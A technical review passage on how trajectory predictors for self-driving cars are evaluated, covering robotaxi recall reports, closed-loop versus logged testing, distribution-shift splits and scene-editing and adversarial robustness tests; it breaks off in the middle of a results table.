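On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane, when it would in fact stop. Zoox found that this could cause a collision only above 40 mph, restricted its vehicles to slower routes, and updated all 270 of them by 17 April. Best-of-K scores ignore the probabilities a predictor assigns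 to its trajectories, so they would not necessarily reveal such an error.

Prediction faults can also be hard to distinguish from other faults in these reports. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a second Zoox recall, of stopped vehicles that could lose track of a person lying beside them and drive off. This is a perception failure, though it also prevents the predictor from forecasting the person's motion. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) followed an NHTSA investigation of 21 incidents and covers 223 test vehicles that could swerve or merge into the path of traffic in the next lane. Avride attributes this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could mean a wrong forecast, a missed vehicle or a bad plan.

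None of these companies reports how its predictor was trained. Waymo and Cruise listed the cause as "not reported" in their recalls of the tow and left-turn software, and Zoox repeated its description of the defect in place of a cause. To establish distribution shift, an investigator would need to know how often similar scenes appeared in the training logs, what happened in them, and what probability the predictor gave to each path. The Phoenix collisions would be a clear case of covariate shift if the logs contained no pickups towed at an angle, but if there were hundreds, the fault would more likely lie in the network's design or training.

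## How the vehicle's own driving changes the traffic it predicts

Even a log with hundreds of examples of a rare event, such as a vehicle being towed at an angle, shows only how traffic moved around the vehicle that recorded it. With a new predictor installed, that vehicle will drive differently, and people nearby will respond to the difference. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting mismatch between recordings and live traffic the "dynamics gap" in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*

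For example, the ego vehicle may need to move into the left lane, where a car is approaching from behind. The predictor forecasts that the car will slow down, so the ego vehicle pulls out and the other driver brakes. The predictor's next input shows the ego vehicle straddling the lane marking and the other car slowing. If the predictor had forecast that the car would keep its speed, the ego vehicle would have waited, the car would have passed, and the next input would have shown a clear lane. Either forecast would have come true because the ego vehicle's response helped bring about the predicted outcome, but a test on a recording would count one of them as an error.

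Write $a$ for what the ego vehicle does next. The probability of a future $y$ in scene $x$ is an average over the ego vehicle's possible actions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, a)$$

Suppose the driver behind brakes in 80% of cases when the ego vehicle pulls out and in 10% when it waits. If the recording vehicle's human drivers pulled out in 70% of such scenes, the car behind braked in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of them. With a cautious planner that pulls out in only 20% of scenes, the car behind will brake in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A predictor trained on the log would still put the probability of braking at 59%. The new planner alone causes this concept shift, since the street and the other drivers are the same. The mix of scenes changes too, because a cautious vehicle spends more time waiting beside gaps that a person would have taken.

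One remedy is to also give the predictor the ego vehicle's intended action, so that it learns $p(y \mid x, a)$, which doesn't depend on how often the planner chooses each action. This requires logs with enough examples of every action. It also assumes that the recorded drivers chose their actions for reasons that are visible in $x$. Suppose people mostly pulled out after the driver behind flashed his headlights to show he would brake for them, and the log doesn't record headlights. The predictor will then treat the braking as a response to pulling out, although people pulled out partly because they expected the driver to brake. A planner that relied on this predictor would pull out in front of drivers who didn't intend to let it in.

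### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, have worked out how much this kind of feedback can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that a learner's actions affect its later inputs, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. They restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at any one step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. If no step can cost more than 1, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

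$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, which is five seconds at ten decisions per second, the extra cost is at most 25. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the bound would be $\varepsilon T$, or 0.5. Doubling the drive to 100 steps quadruples the first bound to 100 and doubles the second to 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by imagining a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane, for instance, reaches a position from which the expert never drove, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs 1 at that step and at each of the remaining $T - t$ steps. The expected cost is therefore

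$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

For the same numbers, this comes to 10.9, which is less than half the bound but more than 20 times the value without compounding. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because it also comes from the expert's driving.

The extra cost grows only linearly with $T$ if the learner's error rate is also $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets into itself, and if the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most $u$. The extra cost is then at most $u\varepsilon T$, or 2.5 for $u = 5$. To achieve this error rate, Ross and colleagues record the situations the learner reaches when it acts, ask the expert what to do in each one, and retrain the learner on everything collected so far.

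These bounds carry over to trajectory predictors only by analogy, because a predictor acts through a planner. A forecast error may not affect the plan if the other car is no threat, or if the planner keeps enough distance that half a metre makes no difference. The planner also replans from fresh forecasts, often several times a second, so it can correct a mistake before the vehicle has moved far. But an error of a few centimetres can change the whole plan if it determines whether a gap looks large enough. The theory is stated in terms of wrong actions, and it includes no rule for converting metres of forecast error into them.

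The cause of the compounding also applies here. A predictor with low error in logged situations can still have high error in situations that the vehicle's own driving creates. Recording drives with the new software and retraining on them should help. This doesn't require an expert to provide the correct answers, because the recordings show what the other road users did next. But the retrained predictor will change the vehicle's driving again, so one round may not be enough.

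### Comparing test errors with driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, to steer from camera images without a planner. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half with the lowest steering errors, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, although leaving out the worse half narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation. Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

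The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two more cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right. Their images resemble what a car sees when it starts to veer off course, so the test then included situations like those that a network's own errors produce.

Developers also use errors on recorded data to decide which version of a network to keep. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, tested this practice on TransFuser, a network that plans the ego vehicle's path from camera and lidar data. In each of four training runs, they saved a version after every five passes through the data. The saved versions then drove ten long routes in a CARLA town that the network had not trained in. The driving score, shown here out of 100, combines route completion with penalties for collisions and ignored signals.

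| How the researchers chose a version | Average driving score | Range over four training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last version saved | 17.1 | 8.9–26.3 |
| Lowest error on recorded data | 17.5 | 13.8–19.8 |
| Best on 6 long practice routes | 15.6 | 12.6–17.7 |
| Best on 22 short practice routes | 23.0 | 12.6–26.7 |
| Best on 12 long practice routes | 27.1 | 22.3–30.8 |

Choosing a model version by its error on recorded data was hardly better than keeping the last version. Practice drives led to better choices, but only if there were enough of them, because with only six routes, one blocked car can dominate the score. CARLA's results also vary somewhat between runs. When Klingner and colleagues repeated the test drives for selected versions, the scores had standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points, so the order of the lowest three methods in the table is uncertain.

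Tran and colleagues compared eight trajectory predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity model to the transformer HiVT. They trained the learned ones on recordings from the SUMMIT traffic simulator, then paired each of the eight with each of two planners. Every pair drove 50 routes among simulated road users who reacted to the ego vehicle. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and the share of time in which another road user was within a metre of the vehicle.

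The average error on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, larger errors were associated with better driving, which the researchers dismiss as implausible. When they measured errors during the simulated drives instead, smaller errors were associated with better driving for both planners. The correlation coefficient shifted by 0.77 with the simple planner and by 1.16 with the sophisticated one. Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77% and 70% of the disparity between test error and driving.

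These percentages are not shares of a whole. For the simple planner, the same calculation attributes another 70% to whether the score counts one predicted path or the best of several. The stronger correlation may also arise because the error measured during a drive reflects the same routes and crowds as the driving score, so difficult routes would worsen both. With only eight predictors, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.7. The experiment shows convincingly that the error on recordings was a poor guide to driving performance, but it is weaker evidence about why.

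Computing time also mattered with the sophisticated planner. When the simulation ran in real time, the driving score was 0.753 with constant velocity and 0.616 with HiVT, because a slow predictor leaves the planner less time to find a good plan. When the simulation ran 30 times slower, the scores rose to 0.761 and 0.753. Benchmarks that score only accuracy would not show this effect of computing time.

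### Perfect forecasts and imperfect driving

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the comparison with stronger networks and scenes from real traffic. They trained on four public datasets, then simulated drives in 50 scenes from a fifth, nuPlan, chosen because the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. One of their planners uses only each road user's most probable path. The other, a branching planner, prepares separate plans for different predicted paths and puts off choosing between them. Each scene gets a driving score from 0 to 1, which is 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision.

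| Predictor | Parameters | minADE on withheld recordings | Score, single-path planner | Score, branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Extrapolation, one or six paths | – | 3.89 or 2.23 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

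Wayformer had the lowest error of the networks, but with the single-path planner its driving score was lower than that of simple extrapolation of current motion, even though extrapolation caused the most collisions with that planner, in 18% of scenes. With the branching planner, every network beat extrapolation, so accuracy helped up to a point, but ranking the networks by error gave a different order from ranking them by driving score. MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, had the best driving score of any network. However, 50 scenes are too few to separate networks with such similar results. With the branching planner, MTR caused collisions in four scenes (8%) and MTR-Mini in one (2%).

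The choice of planner alone made a large difference. With perfect forecasts, the single-path planner caused collisions in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the branching planner.

AutoBot may have scored low with the single-path planner because its forecasts were unstable. They changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's did, which could make a planner switch back and forth between plans. Standard benchmarks can't detect this instability because they require only one forecast per scenario. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between stability and driving performance, but they used different planners, and the branching planner in the newer study was also less sensitive to instability.

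Perfect forecasts were possible in Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations only because the other road users replay their recorded motion and never react. The study therefore includes how forecasts affect the ego vehicle, but not how the ego vehicle affects other road users. MTR's minADE rose from 0.64 metres on nuPlan recordings to 0.94 metres during the simulated drives, but other road users' reactions cannot have contributed to this increase. The researchers attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the chosen scenes.

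### Driver models that crash where people changed lanes

Some planners use a driver model to estimate how other people will respond to each action the vehicle might take. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, note that developers rarely check these models against natural traffic, and propose a two-stage check. The tactical stage identifies which manoeuvre the model performs, such as a lane change. If that behaviour is acceptable, the operational stage examines how the model carries it out, for example how much room it leaves.

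The researchers tested this on a model from a published planner. The model assumes that drivers maximise a reward for keeping their preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and it estimates the weight of each term from recorded driving. The researchers took 5,581 changes to the left lane from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them, leaving 3,279 models, each fitted to one lane change. They then placed each model in the situation it was fitted to and gave it all the surrounding vehicles' future paths.

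All the human drivers had changed lanes without a collision. Only 40.2% of the models changed lanes, while 26.7% collided with another vehicle, 18.1% stayed behind the vehicle in front, and 15.0% left the road. The models that did change lanes were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle ahead as they crossed the lane marking, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers, and they were approaching it faster.

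Average displacement error (ADE) might not have revealed the collisions. If a driver passes a lorry with half a metre to spare and the model's predicted path is 0.6 metres closer, the predicted path hits the lorry. Yet the error is well below the 2-metre threshold for a miss, and the path's ADE may be lower than that of a harmless prediction in which the car brakes a little early.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the reward function, which penalises being inside a fixed-size area around another vehicle. People who change lanes in dense traffic enter this area, and the fitting procedure can match this behaviour only by giving collision avoidance a low weight. The fitted model then gains nothing by entering the penalised area in the left lane, so it stays in its own lane and, because the penalty for a collision is small, runs into the vehicle ahead.

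Other learned driver models may do better than the one in this test, which planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 metres at the average speed in the recordings. Few drivers would change lanes for a benefit that arrives so soon. Even a model that passed both stages of the check could be wrong about how people respond to an automated vehicle, because the highD recordings show people responding to other human drivers.

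### Where simulated road users come from

Closed-loop simulation lets developers see the consequences of a bad forecast without endangering anyone, but the results depend on how the simulated road users behave. If they replay a recording, they can't react to the ego vehicle, so a following car may hit it when the new planner brakes where the recorded driver did not. If they follow rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, they react, but only as the rules allow. Developers can also train them on driving logs to get more varied behaviour.

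Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024) show in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* that human driving is difficult to simulate even when cars only follow one another. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to NGSIM recordings, both to each driver separately and to all the drivers at each site together. The individual fits were more accurate, which suggests that simulating traffic with average drivers loses real variety, but both versions reproduced the recorded speeds poorly. The researchers also trained a more flexible model, built from many small decision trees, to predict how a car's speed changes over the next tenth of a second. It did not predict this well even on its training data, and when it drove a simulated car, its errors accumulated and the speeds drifted from the real ones. Tracking errors in NGSIM may have made the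 task harder, and a large neural network might do better.

The compounding-error bound applies more directly to a simulated driver like this than to a predictor in a vehicle. At every step, the simulator moves the car according to the model's output and uses the result as the next input, with no planner in between that could compensate for a mistake.

Simulated drivers and a predictor trained on the same kind of logs may share the same faults. In the lane-change example, 80% of logged drivers braked when a human driver pulled out, but real drivers might be less willing to make room for a robotaxi and brake in only 50% of cases. The predictor would forecast braking in 80% of cases and the simulated drivers would brake that often, so the forecasts would look accurate in simulation. On a real road, the planner would then pull out in front of drivers who are much less likely to brake. The experiment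 by Tran and colleagues has this limitation, since its predictors learned from recordings of the simulator that later tested them. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's road users still differ from real ones.

A developer can partly guard against this by changing how the simulated drivers behave, for instance by lowering the share who brake from 80% to 50%, and checking whether the planner still leaves enough room. The developer doesn't need to know the true share, but does need to think of which behaviour might differ.

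## Testing on held-out kinds of scene and on edited scenes

A developer who lowers the share of simulated drivers who brake deliberately makes the test differ from the training data. The developer can do the same without a simulator by withholding one kind of recorded scene from training and testing on it, or by editing recorded scenes until they differ from the rest of the log. Both methods cost far less than recording in a new city. They still require a clean split between training and test data, because a test scene is poor evidence if the training set contains nearly the same scene.

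### Keeping related windows together

Suppose a developer cuts a log into windows that start one second apart and randomly assigns 90% of them to the training set and 10% to the test set. A test window from the middle of a drive has two neighbours, one starting a second earlier and the other a second later. The chance that both are also in the test set is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so 99% of such windows have at least one neighbour in the training set. With windows as long as Waymo's, the later neighbour contains all eight seconds that the predictor has to forecast, partly as history and partly as future. A network that has memorised this neighbour can score well without having learned anything general about traffic, a problem researchers call leakage.

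To prevent leakage, the developer assigns whole units, such as drives or places, to either the training set or the test set before cutting the logs into windows. The right unit depends on what will be new to the predictor in deployment.

| Unit kept whole | What test scenarios may still share with training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Road user | the same moment on the same street | error on other people in the same recordings |
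| Drive | streets, often the season | error on new drives along familiar streets |
| Place | sensors, software, regional driving habits | error in new places of a similar kind |
| Period | streets, regular traffic patterns | error on familiar streets at a later date |

Splitting by road user is the weakest of these splits. If two cars are waiting at a red light and the first is in the training set, its recorded future shows when the queue moved off, which largely determines the second car's trajectory. A split by period needs a gap between the training and test periods, since a traffic jam at the end of one may continue into the other. A company that plans to enter a new city next year should split by both place and period.

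A log from only a few places leaves little data for testing, so the developer can train several times, withholding a different place each time, and compare the results. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) describe software that automates such splits in *STEP*. They note that researchers have split the same drone datasets in several ways, including by single random splits and by taking a fraction of the recordings from every location. Published scores on the same dataset may therefore measure different things.

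*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* splits its data by place. The researchers predicted whether cars would change lanes in two sets of German motorway recordings, highD for straight sections and exiD for entries and exits. They trained on locations 0 to 3 of each dataset and tested on locations 4 and 5 of highD and locations 4, 5 and 6 of exiD, so no test vehicle or stretch of road appeared in training. The highD result still comes from only two places, which limits it as evidence about motorways in general.

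Their validation set was less well separated from the training set. The researchers drew 20% of the samples from the training locations, which could put windows of one vehicle in both sets. They then used the validation set to choose the model's settings and the length of its history. This leakage can't inflate the final test score, but it can lead a developer to choose settings that favour memorising. Splitting the validation set by place as well would avoid this, but would require one more location.

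### Withholding one kind of scene

Two motorway locations can differ in layout, speed and traffic density at once, so a higher error at a new location doesn't show which difference caused it. A more targeted split holds out scenes according to one property. The study that proposed road-aligned coordinates held out clusters of scenes, and other researchers have used other properties, so their results are hard to compare.

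Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, propose a common recipe. A characterising function $c$ describes each scenario $s$ by some property $c(s)$, and a splitting function $f$ uses that property to label the scenario as seen or unseen. For example, $c$ could count the cyclists in a scenario, and $f$ could label the 15% of scenarios with the most cyclists as unseen. Developers train and validate only on seen scenarios and test on unseen ones.

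The researchers applied this method to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios in three ways, each time using 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

| Split | What $c$ computes | What $f$ withholds |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | the number of road users that don't influence the ego vehicle, according to human annotators | the 15% of scenes with the most, after removing those road users |
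| EgoSafeShift | a score for the risks that the ego vehicle has to anticipate | the 15% of scenes with the highest scores |
| Environments | a numerical summary of how the roads connect | the groups of layouts most clearly separate from the rest |

For the Environments split, each map was turned into a graph and summarised with NetLSD, a descriptor that simulates how heat would spread through the graph. The summaries were sorted into ten clusters, and the most distinct clusters were withheld. An ordinary random split, called Uniform, was used for comparison.

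They tested four transformers: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer, and a version of MTR they had shrunk to 27 million parameters. A fifth, "naive" network received only the ego vehicle's past motion, without the map or other road users. The table gives the change in minFDE, with six predicted paths, from seen validation scenarios to unseen test scenarios. The last column gives the mean change in the collision rate, which is the share of scenarios where a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path.

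| Split | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Naive | Mean | Mean change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.7% | +1.3% | +0.9% | +0.2% | +1.2% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +27.4% | +23.2% | +21.3% | +21.3% | +12.3% | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +21.2% | +8.1% | +11.5% | +10.6% | +3.0% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +36.6% | +17.5% | +8.0% | +7.6% | −4.6% | +13.0% | −5.4% |

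The designs lost a good deal of accuracy on every split except the random one, which gave no sign of a problem. The published means include the naive network. For the four transformers alone, minFDE rose by an average of 23%, 13% and 17% under the three shifts.

The safety-based split was the mildest of the three by minFDE, but it was the only one that raised the collision rate. Ranking the shifts by displacement error alone would have put them in the wrong order for safety. The lower collision rate under BackgroundAgents does not show that the predictions were safer, because removing road users leaves fewer for a predicted path to hit.

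As in the tests between cities, part of the increase may come from harder scenes. Removing other road users can't affect the naive network's forecasts, but its error rose by 12% under BackgroundAgents. The withheld scenes must therefore be harder to extrapolate, which probably explains part of the transformers' larger increase.

Under the Environments split, the naive network's minFDE fell by 5%. According to Navarro and colleagues, the withheld layouts are mostly long parallel corridors that require little more than driving straight ahead, while the training layouts include dense junctions and parking areas. The transformers became less accurate even on these simpler roads. The split does not test the opposite change, which a company would face if it expanded from wide suburban streets to an old city centre.

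The percentages in the published comparison combine the effects of the withheld scenes' difficulty and their unfamiliarity. To separate the two, one could train a second copy of each network with half of the withheld scenes added to its training data, then test it on the other half. The retrained copies separated these effects for short histories.

### Why a weak predictor can look stable

Navarro and colleagues also condense their results into two scores, quality and stability. Both compare a predictor $p$ with a reference $r$. If $m$ is an error measure such as minFDE, the ratio on each side of the split is

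$$\rho_{\text{seen}} = \frac{m_{\text{seen}}(r)}{m_{\text{seen}}(p)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{m_{\text{unseen}}(r)}{m_{\text{unseen}}(p)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the predictor has a lower error than the reference. The score for one split is the geometric mean of the two ratios, averaged over a set $M$ of five error measures:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\;\rho_{\text{unseen}}}$$

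For quality, the reference is the naive network on the same split. For stability, it is the predictor's own design, trained and tested on the Uniform split. On the Environments split, Wayformer's minFDE was 2.72 metres on seen scenarios and 2.93 on unseen ones, while the naive network's was 8.04 and 7.68. Wayformer's quality on this one measure is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.04}{2.72}\times\frac{7.68}{2.93}} \approx 2.78$$

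On the Uniform split, Wayformer's own errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so its stability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.31}{2.72}\times\frac{2.33}{2.93}} \approx 0.82$$

The same calculation gives the naive network a stability of 1.35, because its errors on the Uniform split were 10.56 and 10.69 metres. By this score it is much more stable than Wayformer, although its forecasts for unseen scenes end 7.7 metres from the true position, compared with 2.9 metres for Wayformer.

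A weak predictor can get a high stability score because the same added error is a smaller fraction of its original error. An extra half metre is a 20% increase on an error of 2.5 metres, but only 5% on an error of 10 metres. A network that ignores the map is also unaffected by an unfamiliar one. Averaged over all five measures and the three shifts, the naive network has the highest stability, at 1.03, and Wayformer has the best quality, at 2.80, with a stability of 0.95. The researchers report both scores for this reason, and stability alone is not enough to judge a predictor.

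A model can have a good stability score even when its error rises on unseen scenarios. Under EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's minFDE was 11% higher on unseen scenarios than on seen ones, but its stability was 1.03. Withholding the riskiest scenes had made the seen scenarios easier than under the Uniform split, and the improvement on those outweighed the decline on the unseen ones.

The researchers trained each network only once per split and attribute all the differences to the shifts, but the naive network's results cast doubt on this. The Uniform and Environments splits divide the same 45,000 scenes, so a fixed predictor would have the same average error over all scenes in both. Yet the naive network's minFDE was about 10.6 metres on both sides of the Uniform split and about 8 metres on both sides of the Environments split, so the copy trained for Environments must have been a better predictor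 overall. The training scenes differed somewhat, but a luckier training run is at least as plausible an explanation. Since this copy is the reference for quality on the Environments split, its good result lowers every other network's quality score there.

Experiments with STEP show how much results can vary between training runs. Schumann and colleagues randomly divided Argoverse 2 into nine parts and trained each design nine times, changing the test part and the random seed each time. AutoBot's scores varied widely, while Wayformer's stayed close together. When scores covered all road users in a scene jointly, FJMP could score better or worse than Wayformer depending on the run. Small differences between the transformers in the ControlledShifts tables could therefore disappear with retraining.

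### Withholding risky scenes

The safety-based split in ControlledShifts adapts work from *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023). Such work is difficult mainly because good driving can make a dangerous situation look harmless. If a driver brakes early for a pedestrian, the recording contains no close encounter, and a search for small distances would miss the danger.

The researchers therefore scored each road user in a scene twice. One score used the recorded motion, including speeds, accelerations and the time left before a collision. The other used an imagined version in which that road user continued along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while the others moved as recorded. They kept the higher score for each road user and combined these into a score for the scene. They then withheld the highest-scoring 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenarios.

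On the withheld scenes, MTR's minADE rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres, and its minFDE stayed at 1.59. But its collision rate more than doubled, from 4.4 to 10.0 collisions per 100 predicted paths. The rate for A-VRNN, an older recurrent network, rose from 4.2 to 9.9. When the researchers instead split the scenes by clusters of road and motion features, as in the study of road-aligned coordinates, MTR's collision rate fell by 15% on the withheld scenes. A network can therefore look safer or much less safe on unfamiliar scenes, depending on which scenes are withheld.

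Part of the doubling comes from the scenes themselves. By the same measure, the recorded paths had 0.5 collisions per 100 in the familiar scenes and 1.7 in the withheld ones. Most of these collisions are presumably near-contacts or tracking errors, since real crashes are rare in the data. Subtracting these rates from MTR's leaves 3.9 and 8.3, so MTR's excess over the recorded paths still roughly doubled.

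As a remedy, Stoler and colleagues gave risky road users more weight in training, added a risk score to the network's input, and trained it to assign a high probability to the path with the fewest collisions. These changes reduced the collision rate on withheld scenes by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN, but they also raised MTR's minADE by 20%, while A-VRNN's minADE improved. For MTR, most of the reduction in collisions came from the training term for collisions, since the risk weights and scores without it raised the collision rate by 3%.

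### Withholding combinations

A predictor's training data may include cars in tight bends and cars overtaking cyclists, but no car overtaking a cyclist in a tight bend. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tests this kind of gap. It gives each of about 500,000 road users from the Waymo data two labels. An "ego" label describes the road user's own motion, lane and nearby signs, and a "social" label describes the surrounding road users and how quickly they are approaching. Both labels come from automatic clustering, with eleven clusters for each type of road user.

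They made two splits from these labels. In the "closed-world" split, the network has trained on every label but not on the withheld combinations. In the "open-world" split, at least one of the two labels is missing from the training data. They trained a small version of MTR, and its errors rose by an average of 5.0% on new combinations and 14.7% on new labels, across minADE, minFDE and a version of minFDE that penalises low confidence.

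This comparison controls for difficulty better than most. Both withheld sets were about 20% harder than the familiar scenes for a simple extrapolation method, and the averages weight easy, medium and hard cases equally. The larger increase in the open-world split is therefore more likely to come from the missing labels than from harder scenes.

Stoler, Francis and Oh's remedy adds a set of small network modules, mixed in different proportions depending on the two contexts, and trains the network to estimate how difficult each case is. They report that it reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, measured between the improved network on withheld scenes and the original network on familiar ones. The remedy looks less effective when each network's results on withheld scenes are compared with its own results on familiar ones.

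| Split | Network | minFDE, familiar | minFDE, withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | original | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 0.36 m |
| New combinations | improved | 4.41 m | 4.84 m | 0.43 m |
| New labels | original | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 0.82 m |
| New labels | improved | 4.28 m | 5.01 m | 0.73 m |

The improved network was more accurate in all four comparisons, and accuracy is what matters on the road. But in the test on new combinations, it improved more on familiar scenes than on withheld ones, so the gap in accuracy between them grew.

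The researchers split the data by road user rather than by scene, because two people in one scene can have very different surroundings. One scene can therefore supply both training and test examples, as with the two cars at the red light, so the true gaps may be larger than the reported ones.

### Removing road users that should not matter

Developers can withhold only the kinds of scene that the log contains, so they have to create any others they want to test. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of editing recorded scenes, including removing road users, changing the map, and altering past motion.

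In 2022, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues published CausalAgents, a benchmark that removes road users from recorded scenes. People labelled the road users that influenced the ego vehicle in each scene. The test removes the others, such as a pedestrian walking away on a distant pavement, and runs the predictor again. If the labels are right, the ego vehicle would have driven the same way without the removed road users, so the recorded future is still the correct answer and the forecast should not change.

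This test uses the same scene before and after the edit, so it avoids the problem with difficulty that affects withheld scenes. The BackgroundAgents split is an exception because it compares edited crowded scenes with unedited quieter ones.

The labels are harder to check than ordinary annotations. Hagenus and colleagues define a non-causal road user as one whose deletion would not change the true path of the road user in question. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a road user, so the annotators have to judge. For example, a driver may have slowed because of a car visible only in the mirror.

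Even with correct labels, a changed forecast isn't always a fault. Cars waiting on a side street may have no influence on the ego vehicle, but they suggest that their light is red and the ego vehicle's is green. If the input doesn't include the lights, a good predictor should use this clue, and could reasonably become less certain when the cars are removed. The test is most convincing for road users that neither influence the ego vehicle nor reveal anything about what it will do.

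### Bending the road

Bahari and colleagues edited the roads in recorded scenes, and most predicted paths then left the road. Their program bends a recorded road into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples, and bends the cars' past paths with it. It then runs the predictor, measures how far the forecast goes off the road, and tries other bends until it finds the worst one for that scene.

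The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the predicted path left the road. It excludes scenes where almost no edit could cause this, such as those with a stationary car, so the percentages are higher than they would be for the full set.

| Method | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripples | Worst of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 92% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| WIMP | 1% | 80% | 71% | 77% | 82% |
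| LaneGCN | 1% | 65% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Model predictive controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original roads, the three networks' predictions almost never left the road, and the researchers found that most of the exceptions were due to map errors. The networks had probably learned to follow only the kinds of road in their training data, but a developer who looked only at the original scenes would conclude that they had learned to follow roads in general.

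The researchers took three steps to address the objection that no real driver could have stayed on the edited roads either. They slowed the past motion where a bend would otherwise have been impossible to drive. They also ran a model predictive controller, a conventional method that calculates a drivable path along the road, and it stayed on the road in every scene. Finally, they searched maps for real places with similar shapes and found some in Paris, New York and Hong Kong. In each city, the predictor they tried left the road at one place and stayed on it at another.

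Given these checks, impossible roads are unlikely to explain the failures. It is less certain that the cars' past motion is realistic. Drivers usually brake before a sharp bend, but slowing the whole history of a car recorded on a straight road may produce a steady approach that few drivers would make. The predictor then lacks the braking that would help it in real traffic. Recording cars at the matching real places would show how much this matters.

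The test also needs no recorded future. Nobody knows exactly where a driver would have gone on a road that doesn't exist, but a path across a field is wrong in nearly every case. Without a recorded future for comparison, though, the test can't detect a forecast that stays on the road but has the car going far too fast.

### Small changes to past motion

An adversarial test leaves the road as it is and slightly alters the recorded past motion. A search procedure looks for the alteration, within a fixed limit, that most increases the predictor's error. The resulting error approximates the worst that a hostile driver could cause through unusual steering and braking, or that an unlucky pattern of tracking errors could cause.

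The limits on edits must account for physics as well as distance. In a track with ten positions per second, moving a single position by 25 centimetres implies an acceleration of about 50 m/s², which no car can reach. Schumann and colleagues altered acceleration and steering instead of positions, so that the altered path remains drivable. Their procedure also limits how far the car's future path can change, because a forecast from altered motion must be compared with a true path that suits that motion.

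The networks were trained on rounD, a dataset of German roundabout recordings, and tested with alterations of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre. Even the smallest limit is about four times the distance error that Yao estimated for Argoverse 2 tracks 20 metres away. The table gives minADE in metres over six predicted paths.

| Network | Unaltered | Attack on this network, up to 0.25 m | Attack on this network, up to 1 m | Attacks on the other two networks, up to 1 m |
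|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 1.79–1.83 |
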